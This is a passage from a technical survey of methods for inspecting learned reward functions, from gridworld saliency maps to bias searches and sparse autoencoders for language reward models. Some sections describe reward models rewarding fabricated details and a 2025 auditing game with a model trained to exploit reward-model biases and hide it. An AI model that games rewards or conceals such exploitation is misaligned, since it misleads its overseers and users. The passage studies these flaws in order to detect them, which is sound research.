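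The faulty rule could still do harm in another environment. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object and earn no true reward.

### The score display in Seaquest

They also trained reward models for two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, in which the reward is 1 when the player scores a point. The models took the four most recent frames as input. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the occlusion maps most consistently highlighted the ball. In Seaquest, they highlighted the score display.

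The difference comes from the timing of the score display. Seaquest updates the score in the same step as the reward, so a network can predict the reward from whether the score's pixels change, without recognising the digits. Breakout updates the score one step too late for this to work. When the researchers removed the display, the Breakout model's predictions stayed the same, while the Seaquest model's became much noisier. They recommend hiding the score when using Atari games to test reward learning.

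They then trained policies for 10 million steps on the true and learned rewards, with and without the display.

| Environment | Return, true reward | Return, learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934.0 | 540.0 |

With the score display hidden, the learned Seaquest reward still produced a return of 540, which was 58% of the return from the true reward. With the display visible, the figure was only 41%, although the learned reward's predictions were much better. Hiding the score lowered the return from the learned reward by 24% in Seaquest and by 37% in Breakout, so the return fell less for the Seaquest model, which the occlusion map had flagged. These differences may be mostly noise, because returns from the true reward also fell, by 47% in Seaquest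 and 28% in Breakout, although the true reward doesn't depend on the display.

### Changes in output that don't affect behaviour

Saliency and occlusion maps treat all changes in output as equally important, although some affect policies far more than others. In the robot's hallway, multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change which room the robot chooses, but swapping the rewards for rooms A and B changes each by only 1 and sends the robot to the wrong room. Similarly, if potential shaping used a potential that depends on the colour of the floor, a saliency map would highlight the floor even though its colour doesn't affect which policy is best.

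Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative because the methods pick up major differences along with many irrelevant ones. They suggest building a better method on a measure such as EPIC. They also warn that their methods can miss faults, so a clean result does not rule them out.

Saliency maps are also easy to over-interpret. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps of game-playing agents. Only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. One popular claim was that Breakout agents aim the ball at tunnels through the bricks, which are often bright on the maps. Atrey and colleagues edited the game's state to move the tunnel sideways. If the claim were right, the bright area should have moved with it, but the pattern did not persist. They conclude that saliency maps are useful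 for exploring hypotheses but can't confirm them. They tested policies, but reward functions have the same problem, so it is worth following up each map with counterfactual inputs, as Michaud and colleagues did.

### Explaining a failure in robot control

Saliency maps have been more informative when researchers combined them with evidence of how a trained policy behaves. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 artificial preferences each.

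| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the failing policy scored higher under the learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward did, so poor policy training can't explain these failures.

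In the reaching task, the robot arm folded up and spun very fast. The training data had contained a weak correlation between speed and reward, and the saliency map showed only a slight positive derivative for joint speed, which is easy to overlook. But the spinning produced speeds so far outside the usual range that even a small derivative added up to a large reward. In the feeding task, the learned reward increased as the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's decreased. In most training runs the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where this works as well as distance does, but the robot learned to move the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

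Tien and colleagues tested the explanation for the reaching task by removing joint angles, speeds and other irrelevant inputs before training the reward model, and the policy improved greatly. This didn't help with the feeding task, because the true reward also uses the misleading input there. These explanations required the policy's behaviour as well as the saliency map, so they came only after a policy had been trained, which inspecting the reward model was supposed to make unnecessary.

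### Searching for the simplest equivalent reward

Erik Jenner and Adam Gleave proposed a way to deal with irrelevant differences in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*. Before plotting a reward function, they search the functions equivalent to it for the one that is easiest to read. They count two functions as equivalent if they differ only by potential shaping. A small neural network Φ with adjustable parameters θ represents the potential, and gradient descent looks for the parameters that minimise

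J(R′), where R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The cost J measures how hard R′ is to read. The search only has to evaluate R, so it works for any kind of reward model.

Jenner and Gleave use two cost functions, because no single one captures everything that makes a reward function readable, and let the user compare the results. The *sparsity* cost is the average of |R′(s,a,s′)| over a chosen set of transitions, and it favours functions that are zero almost everywhere, so that a person has only a few rewards to look at. The *smoothness* cost is the average absolute difference between successive rewards, and it favours rewards that change gradually along a run. Each cost also has a version that replaces |x| with log(1 + |x|), which penalises a few large values less heavily than many small ones.

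For the A, B and G example, the table shows the sparsity cost as the sum of the absolute rewards, with equal weight on each of the four possible transitions.

| Transition | Shaped reward | Original reward | Lowest-cost equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B → B | −0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |
| B → G | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| G → G | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute values | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |

The search replaces the alarming −4 for reaching the goal with a penalty of 0.1 for every step spent waiting at B, rather than restoring the original reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, these penalties add up to 1 if the agent waits forever, so the simplified function and the original rank policies identically. The result is simple, but the developer has to recognise that a penalty for waiting is equivalent to a reward for arriving.

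The method worked well on rewards that Jenner and Gleave had shaped by hand. In a 10 × 10 gridworld with a reward of 1 in one corner, they added shaping based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, or random numbers. The shaped rewards were hard to read, but minimizing either cost function recovered something close to the original in every case. The method also recovered a denser reward for following a diagonal path.

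Learned rewards were much harder to simplify. The researchers trained some gridworld reward models on artificial preferences and others on demonstrations. After the search, the goal tended to stand out a little more in the plots for the models trained on preferences, but these plots were still very noisy. The models trained on demonstrations, using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, differed even more from the true reward. In mountain car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the search made the learned rewards noticeably simpler but didn't remove all the noise.

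The same search gave clean results in mountain car for simple shaped versions of the true reward, so the noise left in the learned rewards was probably real error and not shaping. This doesn't show that the error affects behaviour. Some of the noise could be S′-redistribution, which this method doesn't remove. Jenner and Gleave mention adding it to the permitted changes when a developer knows that the transition dynamics won't change.

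They judged readability by looking at the plots and did not test whether the simplified versions helped other people find more faults. They also note that shaping can make a reward function easier or harder to learn from, so training on the original may produce a different policy from training on the simplified version.

### Decision trees

A decision tree is another readable form for a reward function. It applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether the distance to a wall is below one metre, and each path through the tests ends in a reward. Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos fitted decision trees to existing reward functions in 2019. According to Michaud and colleagues, the method ranks the input features in two ways. The global ranking uses Gini importance, which measures how much the tree's tests of a feature help to separate different rewards. The local ranking uses LIME, which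 fits a simple model to the reward function's outputs around one input. Russell and Santos argue that if the two rankings largely agree, people can trust these features as an explanation of the reward function.

Agreement between the rankings is weak evidence if the tree leaves out part of the reward function. Michaud and colleagues object that a simplified copy can omit the fault a developer is looking for. For example, a tree fitted to an expert's transitions in the Mirage maze would probably miss the false goal, because the expert almost never goes there. Jenner and Gleave's simplified function, by contrast, is equivalent to the original as long as γ stays the same.

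Learning the reward function as a tree from the start avoids this problem, because the agent then trains on the tree itself. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2021) learned trees from preferences and inspected them for faults. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) extended the idea to images, using trees trained by gradient descent.

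Their clearest result comes from CartPole, in which a cart must balance a pole without leaving its track. The true reward is 1 if the pole is within 12° of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. Kalra and Brown trained a three-question tree on preferences between runs of a random policy. The tree correctly rewarded small pole angles but had no clear boundary for the cart's position. In random play the pole usually falls long before the cart reaches the end of the track, so the preferences contained little information about position.

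Policies trained on this tree did about as well from the usual starting position as policies trained on a neural network's rewards, so rollouts from there would not have revealed the missing boundary. Reading the tree revealed it without any policy training. But CartPole has only a few input numbers, and the researchers knew both conditions in advance. Kalra and Brown also found a tradeoff between ease of training and interpretability. Averaging the rewards at the ends of all the paths, weighted by probability, gives the agent a more gradual signal to learn from, while using only the most probable path lets a person trace each reward to a few decisions.

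### Counterfactual trajectories

The researchers made the counterfactual inputs in the gridworld by hand, and each was a single transition. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) generates whole sequences of actions automatically. Each explanation consists of part of a recorded run, an alternative that starts from the same state, and the average reward for both. If a car gets an average reward of 4 when it drives straight and 2 when it swerves, the user can guess that the reward function penalises swerving.

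The search looks for alternatives that score well on a weighted sum of six criteria. The two sequences should be short and similar but have very different rewards. They should begin in a state where the choice of action matters. The alternative should be something a trained policy might plausibly do, and each new explanation should differ from earlier ones. The most successful search method adapted Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many action sequences and explores the promising ones further. It took about 15 seconds per explanation.

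Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations on a reward function learned from demonstrations in a gridworld, where an agent rescues people from a burning building. In place of a user study, they trained a neural network on 800 explanations, described by 46 hand-made features, and had it predict the average rewards of new sequences. Explanations from the tree search led to better predictions than those from a simpler search or from random choices, but the correlation with the actual rewards was at most 0.60, which corresponds to about 36% of the variation. The results may also not carry over to people. Favouring short sequences, for instance, gave the network little or no benefit but may help people, who can compare only a few differences at once.

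Shaping can make these explanations misleading too. Suppose the recorded run in the A, B and G example stays at B for one step and the alternative goes to G. Under the shaped reward, the alternative would get the lower score, and a user would conclude that the reward function discourages reaching the goal. Simplifying the reward function first would help.

User studies of related methods have focused more on agents' behaviour than on learned rewards. Anderson et al. (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, showed 124 people an agent playing a simple strategy game. Some saw saliency maps, some saw bars that broke down the agent's predicted future rewards by type, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the control group did. This is a reason to doubt that saliency maps alone would help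 non-experts judge a reward function.

### Control tasks since 2025

*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, still lists their interpretability as an open challenge. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning only in simplified settings such as gridworlds and Atari games. Recent work on robot control has used altered scenes mostly to measure a suspected fault or to correct it during training.

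*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements. In each of four tasks, a simulated robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data, the larger cube was always red for two of the tasks and always blue for the other two. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still preferred the run with the larger cube. The table gives the results for reward models that use camera images.

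| Task | One task, original colours | One task, swapped | Four tasks, swapped | Four tasks with reasons, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 83% | 17% | 53% | 96% |
| Push | 100% | 61% | 87% | 100% |
| Place | 98% | 46% | 83% | 100% |
| Pull | 100% | 5% | 59% | 98% |

An accuracy of 5% is far worse than guessing, so the reward model for pulling must have relied almost entirely on colour. Its perfect held-out accuracy with the original colours did not reveal this. The test also avoids one weakness of saliency maps, because it counts changes in the ranking rather than in the size of the output. However, someone had to suspect colour before running the test, and the researchers had planted that fault themselves.

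Training one reward model on all four tasks helped because colour no longer predicted the right choice across the whole dataset. The last column adds a short reason to each preference, for example that the cube is larger. The method splits the network's representation of a run into a part that aligns with the reason and a remainder. It trains the first part to explain the preference and the second to give both runs the same reward. The reasons and preferences were artificial, and Hwang and colleagues point out that real reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect.

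People can also correct a reward model by altering the scene. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a robot arm had to learn a feature that depended on its closeness to a laptop, with a cup also in the scene. When people could correct only the robot's movements, every model tested gave high values near the starting positions of both objects, and none learned that only the laptop mattered. When people made corrections by moving the laptop away instead, a model that represents relations between objects learned something close to the right feature.

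*CRED* (2026) uses counterfactual reasoning to choose which comparisons to ask people about. In a user study with a tabletop robot, participants followed instructions that defined the true reward, so the researchers could check the learned rewards against it. CRED's learned rewards had a median correlation of 0.97 with the true reward, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods. The study measured how well the robot learned from people, not how well people understood the learned reward.

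A reward function can be easy to read and still be wrong. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) uses language models to write reward functions as code, which a programmer can read line by line. The average candidate failed, and the system needed several runs to find good ones. It chose among the candidates using performance measures it derived from the task description, without relying on a person to read the code.

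## Testing language reward models with chosen inputs

In a gridworld, researchers can add or remove a goal block and see whether the reward changes. They can test a language reward model similarly, by comparing its scores on texts that differ in a known way. Most of these tests require only the scores, not access to the network's internal features.

Held-out accuracy also comes from comparing scores, but the two responses in a labelled pair usually differ in content, length, tone and layout at once, so a correct ranking doesn't show which difference was responsible. With chosen inputs, the tester chooses the difference in advance and can measure its effect without labels, though someone still has to judge whether the effect is desirable.

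### Scoring every one-word answer

A reward model has a finite vocabulary of tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols that the network processes as single units. Models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and models built on Gemma 2 have about 256,000. Researchers can therefore score every possible one-token answer to a question, though not every possible paragraph. In 2025, Christian and colleagues did this for ten open reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They called the highest-scoring tokens optimal and the lowest-scoring tokens pessimal.

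Nine of the ten reward models were in the top 20 on RewardBench, yet the rankings they produced differed widely. The two models from one developer that favoured "Love" and "Freedom" differed even more in their lowest scores. The one built on Gemma gave its lowest scores to slurs, profanity and words for violent crime, while the one built on Llama gave them mostly to fragments of computer code.

The wording of the question also affected the scores. When it asked for the greatest or best thing, scores separated mildly positive words from very positive ones more sharply than they separated degrees of negativity. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, though only five of the ten models showed the reversal. The "best" and "worst" rankings were not exact opposites, since many tokens scored badly on both questions and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored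 well on both. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking labellers which response is better, and never which is worse, may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses.

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are also more common in English, so the researchers then controlled for how positive each word was. The effect remained in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". Much of the apparent bias toward common words on the "best" and "greatest" questions may therefore have come from the words' meaning.

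### Identity groups and human rankings

Words for Black people and gay people were among the lowest-scoring answers. That alone proves little, because the name of any group of people is an odd answer to the question. A comparison with human choices gives stronger evidence. Visitors to the website EloEverything see two Wikipedia items (things, people or concepts) and choose which they rank higher. Christian and colleagues collected 1.8 million of these choices from 12,515 users and had the reward models score the same 7,000-plus items. The users ranked "Black people" about 200th, while its average rank across the reward models was 6,591st.

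The researchers suggest that such terms often appear in unsafe or rejected responses in preference data, and that reward models therefore learn to penalise the terms themselves. They did not test this explanation, and developers rarely document their training data well enough for anyone to check it.

The reward models' rankings agreed more with one another than with people's rankings. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.55 between two reward models, which means the same order for about 78% of pairs, but only 0.29 between a reward model and the users, which means about 65%. The users ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. However, the users are not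 a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, so errors in the reward models don't explain all of the disagreement.

### From single words to normal responses

A policy normally writes sentences, and reward models learn from sentences. Most tokens in the vocabulary are unfamiliar inputs that no sensible policy would give as an answer, so a statistic over all of them mostly describes the scores of fragments. The top-ranked tokens are more relevant, since "love" is a normal answer to a question that asks for one word.

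Christian and colleagues extended the search to longer answers with an algorithm that swaps tokens in a string, using the gradient of the reward to choose promising swaps. It isn't guaranteed to find the best string, but it finds very high- and low-scoring ones. Some patterns from the single-word test reappeared. In the reward model they searched, code fragments scored badly on both positive and negative questions, and the word "Jews" was in the lowest-scoring short strings for both "greatest" and "worst".

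The longer strings also show that formatting can affect the score more than the choice of word. The token "LOVE" scored 4.6 by itself and 9.0 between pairs of asterisks, which mark bold type. That 4.4-point increase is far larger than the differences among the twenty or so best single tokens, which were all within 0.7 points of one another.

In 2026, Christian and colleagues tested whether the differences between Llama and Gemma depended on one question. They used 54 versions of it, half positive and half negative, and psychologists' lists of words about individual achievement and about relationships. On the positive questions, the reward models built on Llama ranked achievement words higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked relationship words lower. The negative questions reversed both differences. The effect was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

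The base models' word probabilities showed the same difference before any preference training. When the researchers trained their own reward models, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. They needed about 100,000 preference pairs to make it small. But a clear gap still remained between two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs with a method that preserves more of the base model.

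The one-word test therefore detects a real and repeatable property of reward models, but it is less certain whether this property affects a trained policy. In the fine-tuned language models the researchers examined, the most probable words were common openings such as "The" and "A". They also say it is unclear how the reward model's preferences interact with the base model and the KL penalty during training.

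### Changing one attribute of a response

With longer responses, researchers usually pick an attribute, such as a friendly tone, and measure how it affects the score. Simply comparing the average scores of friendly and unfriendly responses can mislead, because the two groups may differ in other ways. If the unfriendly responses also contain more typos, a reward model that penalises typos but ignores tone could appear to favour friendliness.

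Counterfactual rewriting avoids this by comparing two versions of the same response:

1. Take a prompt and a response, and record the reward model's score.
2. Have a language model rewrite the response so that only the chosen attribute changes.
3. Score the new version.
4. Average the difference between the two scores over many responses.

In a simpler variant, a language model writes both versions from scratch. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini wrote two similar responses to each of 1,000 prompts, one with the keyword "AI" and one without it. The reward model under test scored the response with the keyword higher in 76.9% of pairs. Four other reward models favoured the response without it more often.

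Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, used rewriting to explain individual preferences. When a reward model prefers response A to response B, the method rewrites the responses along each of 15 attributes chosen in advance, such as clarity or correctness, and checks whether the preference changes. If making A less clear reverses the preference but making it less friendly doesn't, clarity is part of the explanation. The explanation applies to one pair, whereas averaging over many responses shows how the reward model treats an attribute in general. Every new pair requires new rewrites, and the method can't find a preference for anything outside the 15 attributes.

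### Correcting for side effects of the rewrite

Language models rarely change only what they are told to change when rewriting text. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever attribute it is asked to change. They also had responses rewritten to the opposite sentiment and then back. The reward scores did not return to their original values, as they would have if only the sentiment had changed.

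Their solution is to rewrite every response twice and compare the two rewrites with each other, leaving out the original. For a response y that already has the attribute, the estimate is

R(x, Re(Re(y,0),1)) − R(x, Re(y,0)),

where Re(y,0) is y rewritten to remove the attribute and Re(y,1) is y rewritten to add it. For a response without the attribute, the order is reversed, and the estimate is R(x, Re(y,1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y,1),0)).

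Suppose a reward model gives a film review 5 points, adds 2 for a positive tone and subtracts 1 for typos. The rewriter always fixes typos.

| Original review | Original score | After one rewrite | After two rewrites | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with typos | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 7 − 5 = 2 |
| Negative, with typos | 4 | 7 | 5 | 7 − 4 = 3 | 7 − 5 = 2 |

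The true effect of tone is 2. A single rewrite also corrects the typos, so comparing it with the original mixes the two effects. The double-rewrite comparison avoids this because neither of its texts contains the typos.

Reber and colleagues proved that the double-rewrite estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to that of the attribute. Neither assumption always holds. A rewriter will probably lengthen answers when making them more helpful and shorten them when making them less helpful. Length then changes along with helpfulness in both rewrites, and the correction doesn't remove the effect of length. The additive assumption fails if, say, typos lower the score more in formal answers than in casual ones.

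### Searching for biases nobody has listed

In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five strong reward models and found that well-known problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist. They also found biases towards the styles of particular language models and biases related to the order of the answers. Such tests require someone to think of each attribute to test, so several groups have tried to automate that step.

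Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, count an attribute as a bias if adding it raises the average reward but a separate language model usually prefers the version without it. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge in place of human judges.

For each of 20 topics, their method starts with responses from six language models and their scores. Another language model reads these and suggests attributes that seem to accompany high scores. The method tests each attribute by rewriting responses, keeps the attributes that best combine a higher reward with a worse verdict from the judge, and asks for variations on them. It repeats this for several rounds, as in an evolutionary algorithm, then tests the remaining attributes on new prompts with three different rewriters.

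The target was one of the 8-billion-parameter reward models from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The search produced 17 candidate biases from seven of the 20 topics. Ten of these biases were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge on the final test set.

One surprising candidate was putting three spaces between words. It arose from a single response with a typo, which prompted the suggestion "minor spelling or typographical errors". The reward model penalised such errors, but after two rounds of variations the search reached extra spacing, which the model rewarded. The next round produced triple spacing, which raised the reward by 0.41 on average, although the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 0.41 corresponds to preferring the higher-reward response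 60% of the time, so the effect is modest.

Invented details had a much larger effect. On the topic of plausible-sounding events that never happened, the search found that the reward model favoured made-up quotations from officials. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader attribute, specific but false details about the event. These raised the reward by 2.52, equivalent to the reward model preferring them about 93% of the time, while the judge preferred them 16% of the time. Training on this reward model could therefore encourage a policy to make things up.

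Biases can also depend on the topic. In a broad mixture of prompts, bold type was the only one of seven formatting features that raised the reward. With prompts for how-to guides, lists raised it too. An average over all prompts could hide such a bias.

To save money, Wang and colleagues usually compared a rewritten response with its original and did not use the double-rewrite correction. They relied on agreement among the three rewriters to rule out side effects. Agreement can't rule them out if all three rewriters make the same unrequested improvement, though the instructions told them to leave mistakes alone. Some of the biases may also never matter in training. For example, none of the sampled responses contained triple spaces, and a policy may never try them.

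*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) also avoids a list of attributes, using the reward model itself to guide a search for responses on which the model fails. Wang and colleagues point out that individual failures of this kind are hard to turn into a description of a general bias.

### Turning a reward model into a rubric

Another approach is to find a rubric, a written set of grading rules, that reproduces the reward model's preferences. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, work done at OpenAI, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write such rubrics. A second language model grades pairs of responses using each rubric, and training favours rubrics whose grades match the reward model's preference probabilities.

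They applied this to two reward models, one trained on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the ordinary users' model rewarded usable content such as code and lists, "even if minor inaccuracies" were present, and accepting the user's premise in a confident tone. The rubric for the experts' model penalised made-up specifics and unnecessary options.

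Rubrics are easy to read, but the best ones for the ordinary users' model matched its preferences on only about 76% of new pairs. A rare but serious fault could be among the remaining 24%, which the rubrics don't explain. The method also learns from existing pairs without altering them, so if accurate answers in the data happen to be well formatted, a rubric that rewards formatting may match the reward model even though the model is responding to accuracy.

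### Checking an explanation in both directions

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a suggested explanation for a reward model's preference by adding the behaviour in the explanation to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Suppose a reward model scores response A above response B, and the suggested reason is that A answers the question directly. A language model rewrites B to be more direct, which should raise its score, and A to be less direct, which should lower it. The explanation passes only if both scores change as predicted.

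The researchers used this test to train a language model, the explainer, to suggest better reasons. The explainer first learned from explanations written by GPT-4o. It then suggested several reasons for each of 4,000 pairs, and was trained further to favour reasons that passed the test over those that failed. In the final evaluation, it gave three reasons for each of 300 new pairs. The table shows how often these reasons passed in both directions for three reward models, with a 4-billion-parameter explainer.

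| Source of the explanations | FsfairX 8B | Skywork 1.7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 35% | 38% |
| Explainer, before training on test results | 32% | 27% | 38% |
| Explainer, after training on test results | 48% | 41% | 43% |

Training on the test results clearly helped. The comparison is somewhat unfair to contrastive explanations, because GPT-4o picked three broad attributes from the fixed list for each pair, and the original method looks for a reversed preference instead of a change in score.

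Even with the best explainer, only 48% of the explanations for FsfairX passed in both directions, while 27% passed in only one and 25% in neither. An explanation that fails in both directions is probably wrong, or the rewrites did not properly make the change it describes. One that passes in only one direction may describe a real preference that depends on the rest of the response. For example, adding a summary might raise the score of a rambling answer, while removing one from a clear answer might not change its score.

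A pass isn't proof either, because any change in the right direction counts, however small, and He and colleagues don't report how often random edits would pass. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, the chance of passing both ways would be 25%. It could be higher if rewriting tends to improve weak responses and damage strong ones.

A rewrite can also change more than the intended attribute. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks why cattle can fly. The rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a muddled response, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The suggested reason is that the new response answers directly, but the edit also made it more accurate, because the original had implied that cattle have wings.

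He and colleagues also used the explainer to look for biases. From 50 pairs scored by the Mistral model, they kept explanations that had passed in both directions and came from pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the human label. They grouped these into six possible biases:

- padding an answer with repetition
- using polished or technical language
- repeating the user's own details back to them
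- adding applications the user did not ask about
- using more forceful wording
- giving precise-looking estimates of uncertainty

To correct these biases, the researchers added each one to rejected responses in a preference dataset and trained the reward model further to rank the biased versions lower. The Mistral model's accuracy on a benchmark of reward-hacking examples rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on knowing the biases. For the Skywork model, training on the biased examples raised accuracy only 0.4 percentage points more than training on ordinary data.

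### Tests with planted flaws

Researchers can't tell how many biases any of these searches missed, because nobody has a complete list of a real reward model's flaws. They can get a partial answer by planting a flaw in a reward model and checking whether a search finds it.

Wang and colleagues tested the first step of their search by changing a reward model's scores to favour one of three features: an opening such as "Sure", section headers, or lists. They also added random noise to the scores. The language model that suggests attributes often identified the right feature, even when the noise was much stronger than the planted effect. It did best when only some of the sampled responses had the feature, and worse when the feature was very rare or nearly universal.

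This result is encouraging for common features, but each setting had only ten trials. All three features are also familiar enough that a language model might suggest them without any evidence from the scores. The success under heavy noise may be a sign of this. The test provides little evidence about whether the method would find something as unexpected as triple spacing.

Christian and colleagues planted a preference in a language model in 2026, when they trained a version of Gemma to favour ten words related to authority. They wanted to find it by comparing the word probabilities p and q before and after training. The plain difference log q − log p can be huge for junk tokens that neither version would ever produce. Weighting it by the average probability,

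½(p + q)(log q − log p),

recovered the planted words better than the other measures they tried. They knew which words to look for, so this was a way to choose a measure and not a blind search.

In a blind test in 2025, four teams investigated a language model that its developers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others could test their methods on it. The four teams, however, investigated a policy that had already learned to exploit the biases. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the same kind of blind test on a reward model, in which investigators have to find an unknown flaw before any policy trains on it.

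### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A developer who finds a bias may not be able to remove it safely. Correcting for one feature can cause training to push the policy towards another, which Lamparth and colleagues call *reward bias substitution*. In their main example, a length penalty made a policy's responses shorter but overconfident and less accurate.

Suppose a policy can give three kinds of answer, all equally likely at first. A reward model gives 1 point to any answer, plus 2 if it is long and 1 if it sounds certain. Long answers always include caveats, so none of them sounds certain. A developer then removes the 2 points for length. The last two columns show the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1.

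| Answer | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with caveats | 3 | 1 | 67% | 21% |
| Short, with caveats | 1 | 1 | 9% | 21% |
| Short, sounds certain | 2 | 2 | 24% | 58% |

The correction removed the reward for length, as intended, and left the reward for sounding certain unchanged. But the policy now sounds certain 58% of the time instead of 24%, because long answers no longer compete with confident ones. A rewriting test on the corrected reward model would show that length has no effect. It would reveal the preference for certainty only if someone tested for that too, and even then it wouldn't show that the correction had increased the preference's effect on the policy.

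Whether this is harmful depends on the true reward. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish four outcomes of correcting a bias: the correction succeeds, it improves the policy but strengthens another bias, it strengthens another bias without improving the policy, or it makes the policy worse without strengthening any other bias. They examined 30 published works on reducing biases. None reported the evidence needed to show that a correction had succeeded, though the corrections may still have worked.

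They recommend running their proposed check on optimised policies with at least two starting policies. He and colleagues evaluated their corrected reward models on fixed benchmarks, so their results can't rule out substitution.

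## Reading the internal features of language reward models

Testing a reward model on chosen inputs can find a bias only if a person or search program tries the right change to the text. Reading the model's internal activations might avoid this limitation. If a developer could list everything inside the network that raises a score, an unexpected item might reveal a flaw that nobody had thought to test for.

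### From the last activation to the score

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which every layer of the network revises. A typical reward model takes the final token's activation h after the last layer and computes

r = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

The weights w and the constant b form the reward head. Each number in h contributes separately to the score, but these numbers rarely mean anything individually, because the network tends to spread a concept such as politeness over many of them and to use each one for many concepts.

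A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. Its encoder converts h into a much longer list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation of h by adding up a fixed direction fᵢ for each active feature:

ĥ = c + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …

Training minimises the following loss, averaged over many activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity. With λ = 0.1, activating a feature at strength 2 adds 0.2 to the second term, so it reduces the total loss only if it lowers the squared error by more than 0.2. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k strongest features. Afterwards, a person or a language model labels each feature based on the texts that activate it.

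Because the reward head is linear, the score divides in the same way:

r = constant + z₁(w·f₁) + z₂(w·f₂) + … + w·(h − ĥ)

Each feature contributes its strength times its effect, w·fᵢ. The last term is the part of the score the features don't explain. Suppose an accurate answer in plain text competes with a less accurate one full of bold type.

| Contribution | Plain, accurate | Bold, less accurate |
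|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "Correct calculation", effect 0.5 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| "Bold type", effect 0.3 | 0 × 0.3 = 0 | 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 |
| Unexplained | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Score | 1.6 | 2.6 |

The second answer wins by 1 point. It loses 1 point on the calculation but gains 1.5 from bold type and 0.5 from the unexplained part. Setting the effect of bold type to zero would make the first answer win, 1.6 to 1.1.

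This division is exact only if the autoencoder is applied to the last activation. Many researchers attach it to an earlier layer, and the later layers then combine the features nonlinearly.

### Safety features in preference data

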